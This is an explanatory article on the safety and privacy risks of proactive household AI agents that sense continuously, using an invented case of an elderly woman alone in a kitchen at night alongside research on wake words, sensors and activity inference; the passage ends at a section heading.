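# Safety and privacy risks of household AI agents that act without being asked

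## What a proactive household agent is

A proactive household agent is an AI system that takes in data from cameras, microphones and other sensors in a home, works out what the people there are doing or may need, and makes a suggestion or takes an action that nobody requested. It might mention a pan left on the stove, lock the front door after the last person has gone to bed, or ring a relative because an old man has not got up by noon. The voice assistants that households have bought since the mid-2010s are mostly reactive, meaning that they act when someone asks them to.

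The idea of a proactive agent is older than the language models that now make it practical. Lee (2026), in *Proactive Computing*, traces it to the computer scientist David Tennenhouse, who called for systems that "anticipate our needs and take action on our behalf". Lee places context-aware and predictive systems between reactive machines and the proactive ones Tennenhouse had in mind. A context-aware system adapts to the present situation, as a phone does when it silences notifications during a meeting. A predictive system estimates what will happen next. In Lee's account, a proactive system must also decide whether and how to act on a prediction. For example, predictive software might forecast that a bedroom will be cold at six, while a proactive heating system would also decide whether to turn the radiator up.

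A proactive household agent is appealing because people don't have to ask it for help. Asking requires a person to notice the need, put it into words and pick a time, and someone in serious trouble may not manage any of that. But an agent that doesn't wait for a request has to monitor the home continuously, guess what its sensor readings mean, and sometimes act on that guess while everyone is asleep.

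### Ruth in the kitchen

In an invented household, Ana and Ben live with Ben's mother, Ruth, and a carer visits twice a week. Their agent has access to a kitchen camera, microphones, motion sensors, the front door lock, the family's calendars, a messaging account and a smart hob that it can read and switch off. Ana and Ben chose and installed the agent without Ruth or the carer taking part.

At 02:10 Ruth enters the kitchen. The hob goes on. Then the sensors pick up no motion at all.

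She may be sitting at the table while some milk warms, too still for the motion sensor and outside the camera's view. She may have gone back to bed without the sensor detecting her and left the hob on. Or she may have fallen. The agent can stay silent, speak, message Ben, turn off the hob or call for help. Staying silent is appropriate if she is warming milk, when an ambulance would be absurd, but it could be fatal if she has fallen and needs one.

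### Where automation stops and initiative starts

Suppose Ana had once set a rule to switch the hob off when the kitchen has been still for thirty minutes. At about 02:40 the hob switches off without anyone saying a word. This is not proactive under the definition proposed in *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), although many people would call it that.

Their definition is relative to what they call the task specification, meaning whatever the current request or a preset rule already lays down. An action is a proactive intervention if it meets four conditions:

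- The system itself introduces something that the specification does not entail. This can be an opportunity to help, a time to step in, a subgoal, a move to gather information, or a commitment to some outside action.
- The system has a real alternative, such as silence or simply completing the task as specified.
- It selects the action from beliefs about what the user wants, what the surroundings are like and what would follow.
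- Its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses, or a benefit to a shared task.

Ana's rule fails the first item on that list because it fixes both the trigger and the action in advance. Tang and colleagues give the example of a timer, which starts an interaction but involves no decision. The agent would have acted proactively if it had turned the hob off at 02:16 after weighing the time, the lack of movement and Ruth's usual habits. The condition about alternatives excludes an alarm whose protocol requires it to call an ambulance whenever a fall sensor trips, because the alarm has no option to stay silent.

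Long-term memory and autonomy, which people associate with proactive agents, are optional. A system needs no long-term memory to warn about an immediate hazard, and one that searches years of household records only after an instruction is still reactive. An agent that only offers advice is proactive if it does so without being asked, while one that books an entire holiday unsupervised after a single request is not proactive in this sense.

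The benefit condition requires a good purpose, which makes the definition awkward for studying risk. An agent that suggests a grocery order purely because the shop pays its maker would not count as proactive, though the family would hear the same unrequested suggestion. Lee's definition has no such condition. For thinking about harm, the wider definition is better, in which a proactive agent is any AI system that starts a suggestion or action without being asked. The benefit condition also refers to "the user", although a household may have several. Ben may heartily endorse an agent that tells him when his mother is up at night, but Ruth may not.

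Tang and colleagues sort what an agent can do at each decision point into four modes. In *silent* mode it does nothing visible and goes on observing. To *ask* is to seek a goal, evidence, a preference or permission. To *assist* is to offer information, a suggestion or a draft that the person can reject. To *act* is to use a tool, commit resources or change something in the world. Ruth's night looks like this in those terms:

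| What the agent does | Mode | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing and keeps sensing | silent | It can still step in at 02:15 or 02:20 |
| Asks Ruth aloud whether she is all right | ask | Her answer, or the lack of one, is new evidence |
| Tells Ruth aloud that the hob is on | assist | She can ignore it |
| Messages Ben | assist, or act | Ben wakes, and learns that his mother is up |
| Turns off the hob | act | Ruth can turn it on again |
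| Calls for help | act | Strangers come to the house |

Tang and colleagues warn against ranking the modes from timid to bold. Asking reduces uncertainty but burdens the person who must answer. Assistance leaves people in control, though it can steer their choices or lead them to rely on it. Silently turning off the hob is an action, but it might disturb Ruth much less than a spoken question in a dark kitchen.

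The message to Ben does not fit neatly into any one row, because the four modes describe an agent dealing with one person and a home nearly always has more. For Ben the message is assistance, since he can read or ignore the information, but it also discloses a fact about Ruth, which nobody can undo.

### The loop

Behind each choice of mode is a cycle that runs day and night: the agent senses, infers, decides, acts and remembers.

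Sensors produce a stream of readings, such as motion in the hall, motion in the kitchen and current through the hob. Nearly all of these readings call for no help, so the system first has to pick out the moments that might. This differs from conversation, where the system usually already has a turn to speak and only has to decide what to say.

Next, the agent turns its readings into inferred context, which is what it concludes about people and their situation without being told. In Tang and colleagues' model, the hidden state has five parts: the surroundings and the progress of any task, the person's goals and preferences, how great and urgent the need is, how interruptible the person is, and the longer-run outcomes the person would endorse. The agent observes none of these directly, so it holds a belief, b(s) = P(s | h), which is the probability of each possible state *s* given the history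 *h* of everything sensed, requested, permitted and done so far. If the kitchen stays still for another twenty minutes, the warm milk explanation becomes less likely and the other two become more likely.

The agent decides whether to act by comparing the best available intervention with silence, which has value because it keeps later interventions open. It considers only actions it has permission to take. Tang and colleagues keep permission in a separate ledger that records which objects, purposes and actions someone has authorised, and until when. Evidence about a person's wishes updates the agent's belief, but only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal updates the ledger. Suppose Ruth has never complained when the agent dims her bedside lamp. The agent may conclude that she likes the lamp dimmed, and may even guess that she would not mind it controlling the hob, but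 that guess does not authorise it to do so. It can still ask for permission.

An action has a mode, a content and a manner of delivery. An agent that says "Ruth, is everything all right?" at night is asking, whether it speaks softly from the kitchen speaker or uses every speaker in the house, but the second is more likely to startle her. The action also changes the situation that the agent is trying to read, since a startled person moves.

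Then the agent records what happened. It uses any answer, refusal, correction or indifference in the next round, and over months it builds a picture of the household. But this feedback reveals false alarms, where the agent intervenes unnecessarily, more readily than misses, where it stays silent when someone needs help. If the agent speaks and Ruth snaps at it, it has evidence of a false alarm. If it stays silent, it may never find out that it missed something. Tang and colleagues point out that a system that treats visible acceptance as its reward will favour moments when people accept help easily, and may overlook people who would have benefited. In Ruth's house, the agent could get steadily better at not annoying Ben without getting better at noticing when someone needs help.

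### What a request supplies

A reactive assistant goes through some of the same steps. When Ben calls from bed, "Is the hob off?", the assistant has to interpret sound, consult a device and choose its words. But by asking, Ben has already made several decisions for it.

Ben's question gives the assistant a purpose, which is to tell him whether the kitchen is safe. It also sets the time for the answer, while he is awake and listening. Ben is responsible for the request because he made it, will hear the answer and can object if it is nonsense. The question also limits the data the assistant needs. To say whether the hob is off, it needs the state of the hob, but not the camera, Ruth's calendar or records of her nights over the last six months.

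When nobody has made a request, the agent must guess the purpose itself. At 02:10, it does not know whether it is dealing with a fire risk, a medical emergency or a woman who cannot sleep. It must also choose when to act, and nobody may be ready to listen. Responsibility is shared among the maker that designed the agent, the couple who installed it and perhaps the person who failed to turn it off.

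The limit on data is the hardest of the four to replace. When someone makes a request, the system can use it to work out which facts are relevant and leave the rest alone. An agent looking for needs that nobody has voiced has to examine the facts before it can determine which are relevant. Tang and colleagues recommend that agents sense, remember and retrieve only what is necessary and proportionate to a declared purpose. This is sound advice, and it is workable for a narrow purpose such as "prevent kitchen fires", but a purpose as broad as "help around the house" excludes almost no data.

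Permission granted in advance can restore part of what a request provides. Tang and colleagues suggest tying each authorisation to an object, a purpose and a duration, with separate tiers for reading data, drafting, making reversible changes, communicating with outsiders and making irreversible commitments. For example, Ana might allow the agent, until the end of March, to switch off the hob to prevent a fire. The action then has a purpose and a person responsible for it, and the relevant data are mostly the hob's readings and some sign of whether anyone is cooking, although the agent still has to decide when to act.

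Requests are also an imperfect standard, because they can be vague or seek things the person has no right to. If Ben asks where his mother has been all afternoon, his question has a purpose, comes from a specific person at a specific time, and requires limited data, but he may still have no right to know.

### Information and the setting it came from

That last case needs an idea of privacy that goes beyond whether someone asked. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed one in the article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). Nissenbaum argues that privacy holds when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, and that it doesn't require secrecy or control over every fact about oneself. For example, patients can tell a doctor things they wouldn't tell an employer without losing privacy, but the doctor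 would violate their privacy by passing those things on to the employer.

Five parameters describe a flow of information: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes from sender to recipient. Nissenbaum calls this condition the transmission principle. It can take several forms, such as confidentiality, consent, legal compulsion, or an understanding that both sides will share equally.

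If the agent messages Ben at 02:20, the subject is Ruth, the sender is the agent, the recipient is her son, and the type of information is her movements at night and her use of the hob. If the condition is that Ruth once agreed that Ben should hear about emergencies, most families would find that flow acceptable. Changing the recipient or the condition can make it unacceptable to share the same facts. Sending them to the carer may be appropriate if they bear on Ruth's care, but humiliating otherwise. Sending them to a home insurer would take them outside the family entirely. If Ben received a report every morning, whether or not anything had gone wrong, the emergency arrangement would become surveillance of his mother.

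A request usually settles some of these parameters. The recipient is the person who asks, and the type of information is what they ask for. An agent that speaks up without being asked has to choose the recipient, the type of information and the occasion itself, and it can get any of them wrong even if everything it says is true.

Homes make this difficult because several settings share the same rooms. The kitchen is where the family eats, the carer works and Ana takes calls from her office, and each of those settings has its own norms about who may know what. There are also no settled norms for an agent that can report on the people in the kitchen. Nissenbaum's procedure for new technology starts from the norms already in force and treats a departure from them as suspect. The next step is to judge whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one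 did. It probably does when an agent calls an ambulance for someone lying on the floor, but this is much less obvious when the agent counts how often someone gets up.

### What products do unasked in late 2026

Ruth's agent is fictional, but shops sell most of its parts. When current products act without a request, they mostly give people information.

Camera alerts are the most common case. Google's *Gemini for Home*, the launch announcement for the assistant that replaces Google Assistant on its speakers and displays, describes alerts that explain a scene. The new alerts can report that a delivery driver is leaving a parcel on the porch, where older cameras reported only a person and a package. A feature called Home Brief summarizes the important events from hours of footage each evening. Both come with a subscription that started at $10 a month. Apple's *Home app* page also describes activity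 notifications and summaries of what cameras have recorded. Ugreen, a Chinese electronics company, emphasized processing data inside the home when it announced its HomeAgent hubs in September 2026. CGMagazine's *UGREEN HomeAgent Wants To Bring AI Smart Home Control Back* lists the hubs' alerts for people, vehicles, pets and packages. Owners can also ask for a spoken alert when, for example, a baby cries, according to ChannelNews' *IFA 2026* (2026).

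By the strict test, much of this is automation, because the owner switched on the alerts and the evening summary is sent at a fixed time. But the AI model judges what happened and which events matter, and that is enough to cause trouble. If the summary mentions that the carer arrived at 9:40, Ana and Ben, who pay her, get a report on her punctuality that they may not have asked for.

Suggestions go a step further. In an overview of its announcements for the January CES trade show, Amazon (2026) says its AI assistant, Alexa+, presents information before customers ask for it. It also lists practical abilities such as managing calendars, controlling smart homes and making reservations, but gives no example of Alexa+ doing any of these unprompted.

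Apple's HomeView, a home display that went on sale on 13 November 2026, takes less initiative than its sensors would allow. Apple says it recognises up to six people and switches from a shared screen to a personal one when it recognises someone. It also shows more detail as someone walks closer. It makes both changes without being asked, but MacRumors' *Apple HomeView* explains that users must start Siri with a spoken command or a swipe. Siri can use a person's messages and calendar only after authentication and with that person's iPhone or iPad nearby.

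Actions still depend mainly on rules the owner has made. Google lets people describe an automation in ordinary language, such as turning on the porch lights and locking the front door at sunset, and the system then builds it. Apple ties automations to the time of day, a person's location or sensor data. Google's announcement also calls Gemini a "proactive partner" because, when someone asks for the ingredients for Pad Thai, it can work them out and add them to a shopping list. Under Tang and colleagues' definition, filling in the list is only a detail of carrying out that request.

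Some products fall between preset automation and proactive agents. The SwitchBot AI Hub, which also does much of its work locally, uses a model that interprets camera images to decide whether to run a preset action. Connectivity Standards Alliance's *SwitchBot AI Hub* gives the example of a floor lamp that turns on when the system detects someone using a phone. The owner sets the action and the condition, but the model judges whether the condition is met. A wrong judgement therefore operates a device in the home, whereas in a system that only sends alerts it would produce a mistaken notification.

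Amazon's earlier Alexa could already act without being asked, in a small way. From 2021, owners could let a feature called Hunches turn off lights or lower the heating when the system inferred that everyone was out or asleep. Bee, a wearable assistant that Amazon now owns, is a newer example. Amazon says that when the wearer talks about a meeting to arrange or an email to write, Bee can prepare the invitation or the message and "handle it for you". The wearer may have made the remark to another person without asking Bee to do anything, and the other people in the conversation have not asked it to act either.

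The makers of local hubs have similar ambitions for the house itself. Ugreen's sales director for North America told CGMagazine that the next smart home should "understand, assist, and act while keeping users in control". Eufy, another maker of home cameras, has announced EdgeAgent, a system with threat detection and automated security responses, for the second half of 2026, according to T3's *Eufy announces new AI-powered smart home security platform with no monthly fees*. None of these products is an agent that would assess Ruth's stillness and decide whether to call her son or an ambulance. But HomeView can already control door locks and thermostats, recognise family members and, when their phones are nearby, read their calendars.

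## Sensing that never switches off

A smart speaker's microphones run all day, but the speaker sends audio out only after it detects a wake word, a phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri" that signals a request is coming. A proactive agent can't depend on a wake word, because the people it is meant to help may never say one.

### How a wake word limits capture

The microphones feed a short stretch of sound into the device's memory, where newer sound keeps overwriting it. A small program on the device, the detector, compares this sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the device keeps no recording and sends no audio to the company's servers until the detector finds a match.

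When the detector finds a match, a light comes on and the device starts streaming. The stream includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word, which the device still had in memory. A more powerful system on Amazon's servers then checks the audio for the wake word again. If it confirms the match, Alexa handles the request, and the stream closes once the system determines that the exchange is over. If it doesn't, Amazon stops processing the audio and ends the stream.

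This second check, on the server, corrects many of the detector's mistakes, but only after some audio from the room has left the house.

The wake word also controls only the audio. If a household links its thermostat to Alexa, Amazon may receive the new setting even when someone turns the dial by hand. The same would apply to a linked hob.

Amazon has also loosened the control on audio. Follow Up Mode lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word, and Amazon turns it on when a customer joins Alexa+. On some Echo displays, a person can interrupt Alexa without the wake word if the camera shows them facing the screen. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may mistake a remark to someone else for a follow-up request. If Ben asks about the weather and then asks Ruth whether she has taken her tablets, Alexa could send both questions to Amazon.

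### When speakers wake by mistake

A false activation happens when a device starts recording or responding though nobody addressed it. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happened with seven speakers running assistants from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. They put the speakers in a sound-insulated cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from twelve television shows, more than a million words. They did this twice in the United States and twice in Britain.

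The researchers filmed the lights that come on when a speaker activates. They also examined network traffic and, for Amazon and Google, the companies' logs of recordings. They counted an activation as false if the subtitles from the surrounding seconds did not contain the wake word.

In the American rounds, the Harman Kardon Invoke activated by mistake at 54 different points in the 134 hours of dialogue. An older Echo Dot set to respond to "Echo" did so at 53 and Apple's HomePod at 51, so each speaker averaged about one point every two and a half hours. The study's headline figure of 0.95 false activations an hour is the highest rate for any one speaker on any one show, recorded by the same Echo Dot during *Riverdale*. A newer Echo Dot set to "Alexa" never exceeded 0.18 an hour on any show.

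Most false activations lasted only a few seconds, but one in ten on the HomePod lasted ten seconds or more, long enough for someone to repeat what a doctor told them.

Some of the triggers sounded a little like the wake word. "Head coach" and "pickle" could set off a speaker waiting for "Echo", and "I'm sorry" could set off one waiting for "Hey Siri". Many others did not obviously resemble the wake word, and most occurred in fewer than a quarter of the replays, so an owner would find it hard to learn which words to avoid. Dubois and colleagues noticed more false activations with Spanish dialogue, heavy accents and low voices. They suggest that people who speak English unclearly, or from far away, may be at higher risk, though they could not test this properly. In Ruth's house, those people might include a carer with a strong accent, or Ruth herself when she mutters at night.

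The detectors also missed real wake words. The word "computer" appeared sixty times in the subtitles but activated a speaker set to that word only twelve times, perhaps because the makers try to have the speaker ignore it in the middle of a sentence. A less sensitive detector would make fewer accidental recordings, but people would have to repeat more requests. The researchers proposed letting owners choose the balance. They also proposed moving the server's second check onto the speaker, so that rejected audio would never leave the house.

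These numbers come from tests run between November 2019 and February 2020 on speakers that the makers have since replaced, and the tests used television drama, which only roughly resembles family conversation. Amazon says that the AZ3 chip in the Echo devices it announced in 2025 improves Alexa's wake word detection by over 50%. That could mean fewer missed wake words, fewer false activations or both, and Amazon gives no rate for either. The older figures show that accidental recording was common in rooms with a lot of talking, but they don't establish how often a speaker sold this winter will do it.

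### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

In July 2019 the *Guardian* reported that, according to an anonymous contractor who checked Siri recordings, accidental activations routinely captured sensitive audio, as Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* recounts. In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $95 million settlement of the resulting lawsuit. The settlement covers American owners of Siri devices whose private communications Apple obtained, or shared with others, through an unintended activation between September 2014 and the end of 2024.

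Owners could claim up to $20 each for as many as five devices, according to ClassAction.org's *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019. Axios' *Apple reaches $95 million settlement in Siri lawsuit. What to know* (2025) quotes the agreement, in which Apple "continues to deny any and all alleged wrongdoing and liability".

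Google agreed to pay $68 million in a similar case in January 2026. Users said that Google Assistant had recorded them after mistaking other speech for its wake words, and that they then received targeted ads (Insurance Journal, *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026). Google also denied wrongdoing. The court gave the settlement final approval in October. Lawyers will get $22.7 million, and 1.49 million claimants will get between $2 and $56 each (Rijo, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, 2026).

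Because both companies settled, neither case established how often the assistants recorded people by mistake or whether anyone used the recordings to choose advertisements. Both cases rested on a shared understanding of the wake word's purpose. Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026) describes the wake word as a privacy gate that allegedly failed. A proactive agent has no such gate, so it could be working as intended when it records a remark that wasn't addressed to it.

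### Noticing a need that nobody announces

A wake word works because it is a fixed phrase that engineers know beforehand and a person says on purpose. If Ruth has fallen and can speak, she can say "Alexa, call for help". With a subscription to Alexa Emergency Assist, that connects her to a trained agent who can send for an ambulance. If she is unconscious, she cannot say the phrase, and Amazon warns that the service cannot contact the emergency services automatically.

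Detectors for other fixed patterns help to some extent. Amazon lets owners set supported Echo devices to detect smoke alarms, carbon monoxide alarms and breaking glass, and to start preset routines when they detect snoring or coughing. These detectors work much like the wake-word detector. With Emergency Assist, the device stores and sends no audio until it detects a sound the owner selected, and with the routines it stores and sends none at all.

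But someone has to choose the trigger sound in advance, and no sound indicates that an old woman has gone quiet with the hob on. Her stillness is worrying because of the hour, the hob and her usual night-time routine. To learn that routine, the agent must have monitored her on many nights, including those when she needed no help.

Another detector can therefore replace the wake word only when the agent's purpose is narrow. Otherwise the agent must keep sensing and review what it has sensed. It could do all this inside the home without continuously streaming data to a company, but a device in the kitchen would still be collecting data about Ruth all the time.

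### What the sensors can and cannot detect

Amazon's Omnisense platform, introduced in 2025, combines many kinds of sensing in one product. It uses audio, ultrasound, Wi-Fi radar, an accelerometer, Wi-Fi channel state information and, on the new Echo Show displays, a 13-megapixel camera. Channel state information describes how walls, furniture and bodies alter a Wi-Fi signal between two devices. Amazon (2026) announced two camera-free speakers for India and said that Omnisense lets them detect presence, motion and temperature.

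Amazon gives two examples of what Omnisense is for. Alexa can start a morning routine when it recognises a particular person, and it can warn that the garage door is unlocked after ten at night. *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, from Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, presents both as cases of Alexa+ learning the patterns of a home. Recognising a person requires a camera or a voice profile, but the garage warning needs only a clock and a lock that reports its state, so a household could have that warning without any sensor pointed at people.

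**Motion sensors** are the simplest. The common type responds when a warm body moves across its field of view, and reports only that something moved. It can't distinguish Ruth from Ben, and it stops detecting anyone who sits still, so "no motion" is weak evidence that Ruth's kitchen is empty.

**Ultrasound** can detect small movements better. Amazon Science's *The science behind ultrasonic motion sensing for Echo* explains Amazon's version. An Echo speaker emits a tone too high for people to hear, and its microphones pick up the reflections. A moving body shifts the frequency of the reflection, as a police siren changes pitch when it passes. This works in the dark, and it mostly senses one room because plasterboard blocks ultrasound.

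A rotating fan produces a reflection much like a person's, so Amazon trained a neural network to tell them apart. Someone who turns a page or lifts a cup gives only a faint signal, so the software becomes more sensitive after a large movement, such as a person walking in, and then looks for small ones. This could help it detect a woman drinking milk in the kitchen, but it might not help it detect a woman lying motionless on the floor.

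At close range, ultrasound can pick up much more. Amazon's Echo Time, an alarm clock announced in October 2026, uses it to sense its owner's breathing and choose when to wake them, according to *Amazon puts a camera in its Echo Studio so Alexa can see* (Popa, 2026). The owner has to opt in. The clock has no camera, so many people would assume it senses very little.

Radio signals pass through plasterboard, so **Wi-Fi sensing** can cover more than one room and works without light or a clear view. But movement in the hall may look like movement in the kitchen. Amazon Science gives the risk of detecting motion in other rooms as a reason for choosing ultrasound over radio. In a block of flats, the other room may belong to a neighbour who doesn't know about the agent.

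**Microphones** pick up sound from around corners and in darkness. They can detect a thud, a smoke alarm or a call for help, but may miss a person who collapses quietly into a chair. They also collect speech, which is far more than an agent needs to detect a fall. On Echo devices, the button that cuts power to the microphones also stops ultrasonic sensing, because the two share hardware. If Ana presses it before a work call and forgets to press it again, some of the sensing that might help Ruth stays off.

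**Cameras** provide the most detail, such as who is in the room, whether she is standing or lying down, and what she is holding. Alexa's visual ID feature turns images of a face into a numerical description so that a device can recognise its owner. But a camera can't see behind a table or outside its frame, and an ordinary one sees little in the dark. The Echo Show 16, announced in October 2026, is the first Echo Show with night vision. A camera that could show Ruth on the floor would also record her nightdress and any hospital letter she left on the worktop.

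### A speaker with a camera

The Echo Studio with Home Camera, which Amazon began selling on 28 October 2026, adds a 13-megapixel camera to a speaker with microphones and Omnisense. *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the camera is the only difference from the 2025 model. The camera raises the price by $30 to $249.99, and Amazon still sells the version without one. A button turns off the microphones and camera, and an indicator shows when the camera is streaming to the cloud.

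Amazon suggests modest uses. Someone can hold up a board game and ask for the rules, or show Alexa a cereal box to reorder it. Owners can also look into the room from the Alexa app while they are out. All of these uses start with a request, so they don't by themselves make the speaker proactive.

However, a request protects only the person who makes it. If Ana looks into the kitchen from her office while Ruth is having lunch, Ruth may see the indicator, but she didn't ask to be on camera. Some sensing also happens without any request. Amazon says that Echo devices with cameras send data to the cloud about events such as a person being nearby, and that it uses this data to provide, improve and personalise its services.

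Kerns doubts that one device can do both jobs well, since the best place for a speaker may give the camera a poor view. A poor view is a safety problem if the agent is watching over someone. Ana might put the speaker where the music sounds best and assume its camera covers the kitchen table.

### Designs that sense less

The camera in Ruth's kitchen doesn't have to run all night. In a staged design, a coarse sensor runs continuously and a more revealing one comes on only when the first detects something worth checking. A motion sensor and the hob's readings would be enough to show that the hob has been on for five minutes with nobody moving. The camera could then come on at 02:15, check the floor and switch off.

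Some Echo devices already do something similar for the trivial purpose of stopping a timer. When the timer rings, a feature called Gestures checks the camera's images for a raised palm. It processes the images on the device and sends none of them to the cloud. People in the room can hear the timer, so they have some idea of when the feature is active, whereas in Ruth's case the trigger would be silence.

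Staging can greatly reduce the amount of video. Suppose the first stage triggers wrongly twice a day and the camera records for thirty seconds each time. The household would be on camera by mistake for about six hours a year, compared with 8,760 hours for a camera that never stops. But the coarse sensors would still log when Ruth gets up every night. The camera would also come on when she is most likely to be on the floor, hurt or half dressed, so even the little footage it takes could be very humiliating.

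A staged design also carries a safety risk. If Ruth fell at 02:11, the camera would show only what came after the fall, and only if she was in view. If the coarse sensor mistakes a curtain for a person moving about, the camera may never come on. Lowering the trigger's threshold would reduce such misses but, as with a wake word, would also increase the recording that the design was supposed to avoid.

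Another approach is for a model in the home to describe the video in text, such as "woman enters kitchen, turns on hob, leaves frame", and then delete the images. Anyone who later got hold of the record could not see Ruth's body or face, but they could read when she got up, what she did and perhaps her name, and they could search months of entries in a second.

Text also takes little storage. One line of a hundred characters every minute takes about 53 megabytes a year, while video at a modest one megabit per second takes nearly four terabytes. A household that would have to delete its video after a few weeks could keep the text for decades. The text also preserves the model's mistakes. If the model wrote "woman sits down" when Ruth fell, and only the text was kept, nobody could check the images.

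### The kitchen at 02:10

Suppose that Ana and Ben had bought an ordinary wake-word speaker and linked it only to the hob, the front door lock and the family's calendars. With that speaker, and with the agent they actually have, these are the signals available just after Ruth turns on the hob:

| Source | Wake-word speaker | Agent that senses continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones | A moment of sound in the device's memory, about to disappear, and the detector's result: no match | Footsteps, the click of the hob, anything Ruth mutters, any thud |
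| Motion sensors | None linked | Movement in the hall, then in the kitchen, then none |
| Kitchen camera | None linked | Ruth coming in, if there is enough light, until she leaves the frame |
| Hob | On since 02:10 | On since 02:10 |
| Front door lock | Locked | Locked |
| Calendars | Linked, but no request to consult them | No visitor due before morning, along with everyone's other appointments |
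| Earlier nights | Times when the hob went on or the door opened | The same times, plus when people got up, where they went and how long they stayed |

The wake-word speaker barely intrudes on Ruth's privacy, but it also has no basis for helping her. Although the linked hob shows that somebody turned it on at ten past two, nothing identifies that person as Ruth or shows that she has stopped moving.

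The continuous agent has a detailed record of the last few minutes and many earlier nights, but no sensor in the table directly measures whether she is hurt. If she is out of the camera's view, a thud may be the only sign that she has fallen rather than gone to get warm milk.

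## Inferring what people are doing and what they need

To help Ruth, or to have a good reason to leave her alone, the agent has to infer from its sensor readings what she is doing and what she needs. For example, it might infer that she can't sleep, is warming some milk and needs nothing.

That statement includes who the person is, what she is doing, why she is doing it and that she is fine. The hob reading supports only the part about warming something. The rest comes from what the agent has stored about the family and what it assumes about people in general, so two agents with identical sensors could reach quite different conclusions.

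### From readings to words

An older method of recognising activities computes numerical features, such as how often each sensor fired in the past ten minutes, and trains a classifier on examples that people have given labels such as "cooking" or "sleeping". The classifier can output only labels that appear in its training examples.

Many newer systems turn the signals into text instead. A motion sensor's output becomes a line with a time and a room, a speech recogniser transcribes talk, and a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) captions the video. The system adds stored information about the person, such as habits, preferences and recent events. It gives all of this to a language model, which infers the likely activity and whether anyone needs help. For Ruth, the input might include "02:10, hob on", "no motion since 02:11" and a note that she usually sleeps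 until seven.

A language model doesn't need a list of permitted labels, so it can describe situations its developers never thought of, and it can also name an illness. It fills gaps in the sensor readings using what it has learned about how people usually spend their days.

### One day in an apartment, 2024

In 2024 researchers tested how much GPT-4 could work out from ordinary sensors. They used recordings from CASAS, a research project that had equipped about thirty apartments with sensors and labelled the residents' activities. The apartment in their main test had one resident, four motion sensors, four thermometers and a door sensor. The researchers acted as a burglar or stalker who had obtained the data but had no technical training. They uploaded one day of readings through the standard chat interface and asked for a timeline of what the resident did.

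GPT-4 got 14 of the 24 hours right. It did well until late morning. Then it inserted a lunch and a dinner at times when the kitchen sensors had detected nothing, and it missed the hours when the resident was out.

Six of the fourteen correct hours were sleep between midnight and 6 a.m., which anyone, including GPT-4, could have guessed without the data. When the researchers ran the same request with no readings, GPT-4 produced a believable day, and when they told it the resident was a baker, it produced a believable baker's day. So the score of fourteen hours combines what GPT-4 inferred from the readings with what it would have guessed anyway, and the test doesn't separate the two.

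This kind of error matters for safety because the assumptions are least reliable when something unusual is going on. If an agent assumes that Ruth has had lunch because people have lunch, it won't notice that she has stopped eating.

The other tests mostly went worse:

- Asked for the resident's routine over a week, GPT-4 produced only one usable report. It listed ten activities for each of seven days, and 11 of the 70 entries were right.
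- In a second apartment, GPT-4 spotted both of the week's oddities, a door left open for over an hour and an office light left on for more than ten. In the first apartment it reported only oddities that had not happened.
- GPT-4o, the newer model, did worse than GPT-4 on the single day. Its timelines had gaps, activities lasting one minute and labels such as "Unknown".
- A longer, more structured prompt with weeks of labelled examples from the same apartment made the answers less accurate in almost every run. The researchers suspected that the chat system had cut off part of the long input without telling them.

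GPT-4 and GPT-4o are long out of date, and the researchers deliberately used them in the crudest way, so these numbers are a poor guide to what someone could learn from the same file today. Newer systems prepare the readings before giving them to the model, add a profile of the person, and use a model trained for this task.

### ContextAgent

In *ContextAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built such a system for someone who wears smart glasses and earphones. A vision-language model describes what the wearer sees, a speech recogniser transcribes what the wearer hears, and the system adds notifications from the phone. They gave the vision-language model examples of useful descriptions, because without them it tended to leave out details that hint at a need. In one case, it described a person sitting on the floor tying a shoe, and mentioned the gym and the equipment only when it had the examples.

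A second language model receives this description along with a persona, a short text about the wearer's identity, preferences and past behaviour. It writes out its reasoning, then rates the need for help from 1 to 5. If the rating is 3 or more, the system steps in. For example, if the wearer reaches a bus stop just after the bus has left, it can look up the next one. Yang and colleagues trained this second model on reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written.

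They tested it on 1,000 everyday situations. Annotators wrote 200 examples, language models generated more like them, and annotators checked the results. For 300 situations, the researchers also found or recorded matching video and sound, much of it stock footage filmed from the wearer's point of view.

Using a model with 7 billion parameters, ContextAgent agreed with the annotators about whether to help in 89.4% of cases. It offered unneeded help in 9.1% and missed a need in 1.3%. Its accuracy was up to 90.9% on kinds of situations left out of its training. It was weaker at working out how to help, scoring 0.65 out of 1 for choosing the right tools and 0.46 for filling in their details correctly.

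The researchers also removed the personas from training and testing, using a slightly larger model of 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Persona | Agreed with annotators | Missed a need | Offered unneeded help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 written situations | yes | 87.4% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 written situations | no | 80.6% | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| 300 situations with video and sound | yes | 83.0% | 7.0% | 10.0% |
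| 300 situations with video and sound | no | 72.0% | 15.0% | 13.0% |

The persona helped more when the system had to interpret actual video. Removing it in that setting more than doubled the share of needs the system missed. A company that wants its agent to notice trouble therefore has a good technical reason to keep a profile of everyone in the house.

In these tests, though, the situations came with personas that the system could treat as accurate. A household agent would have to write its own personas. Yang and colleagues suggest that a language model could keep a persona up to date using inferences from past sensor data, including everyday conversations.

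### ProAgent and the growing profile

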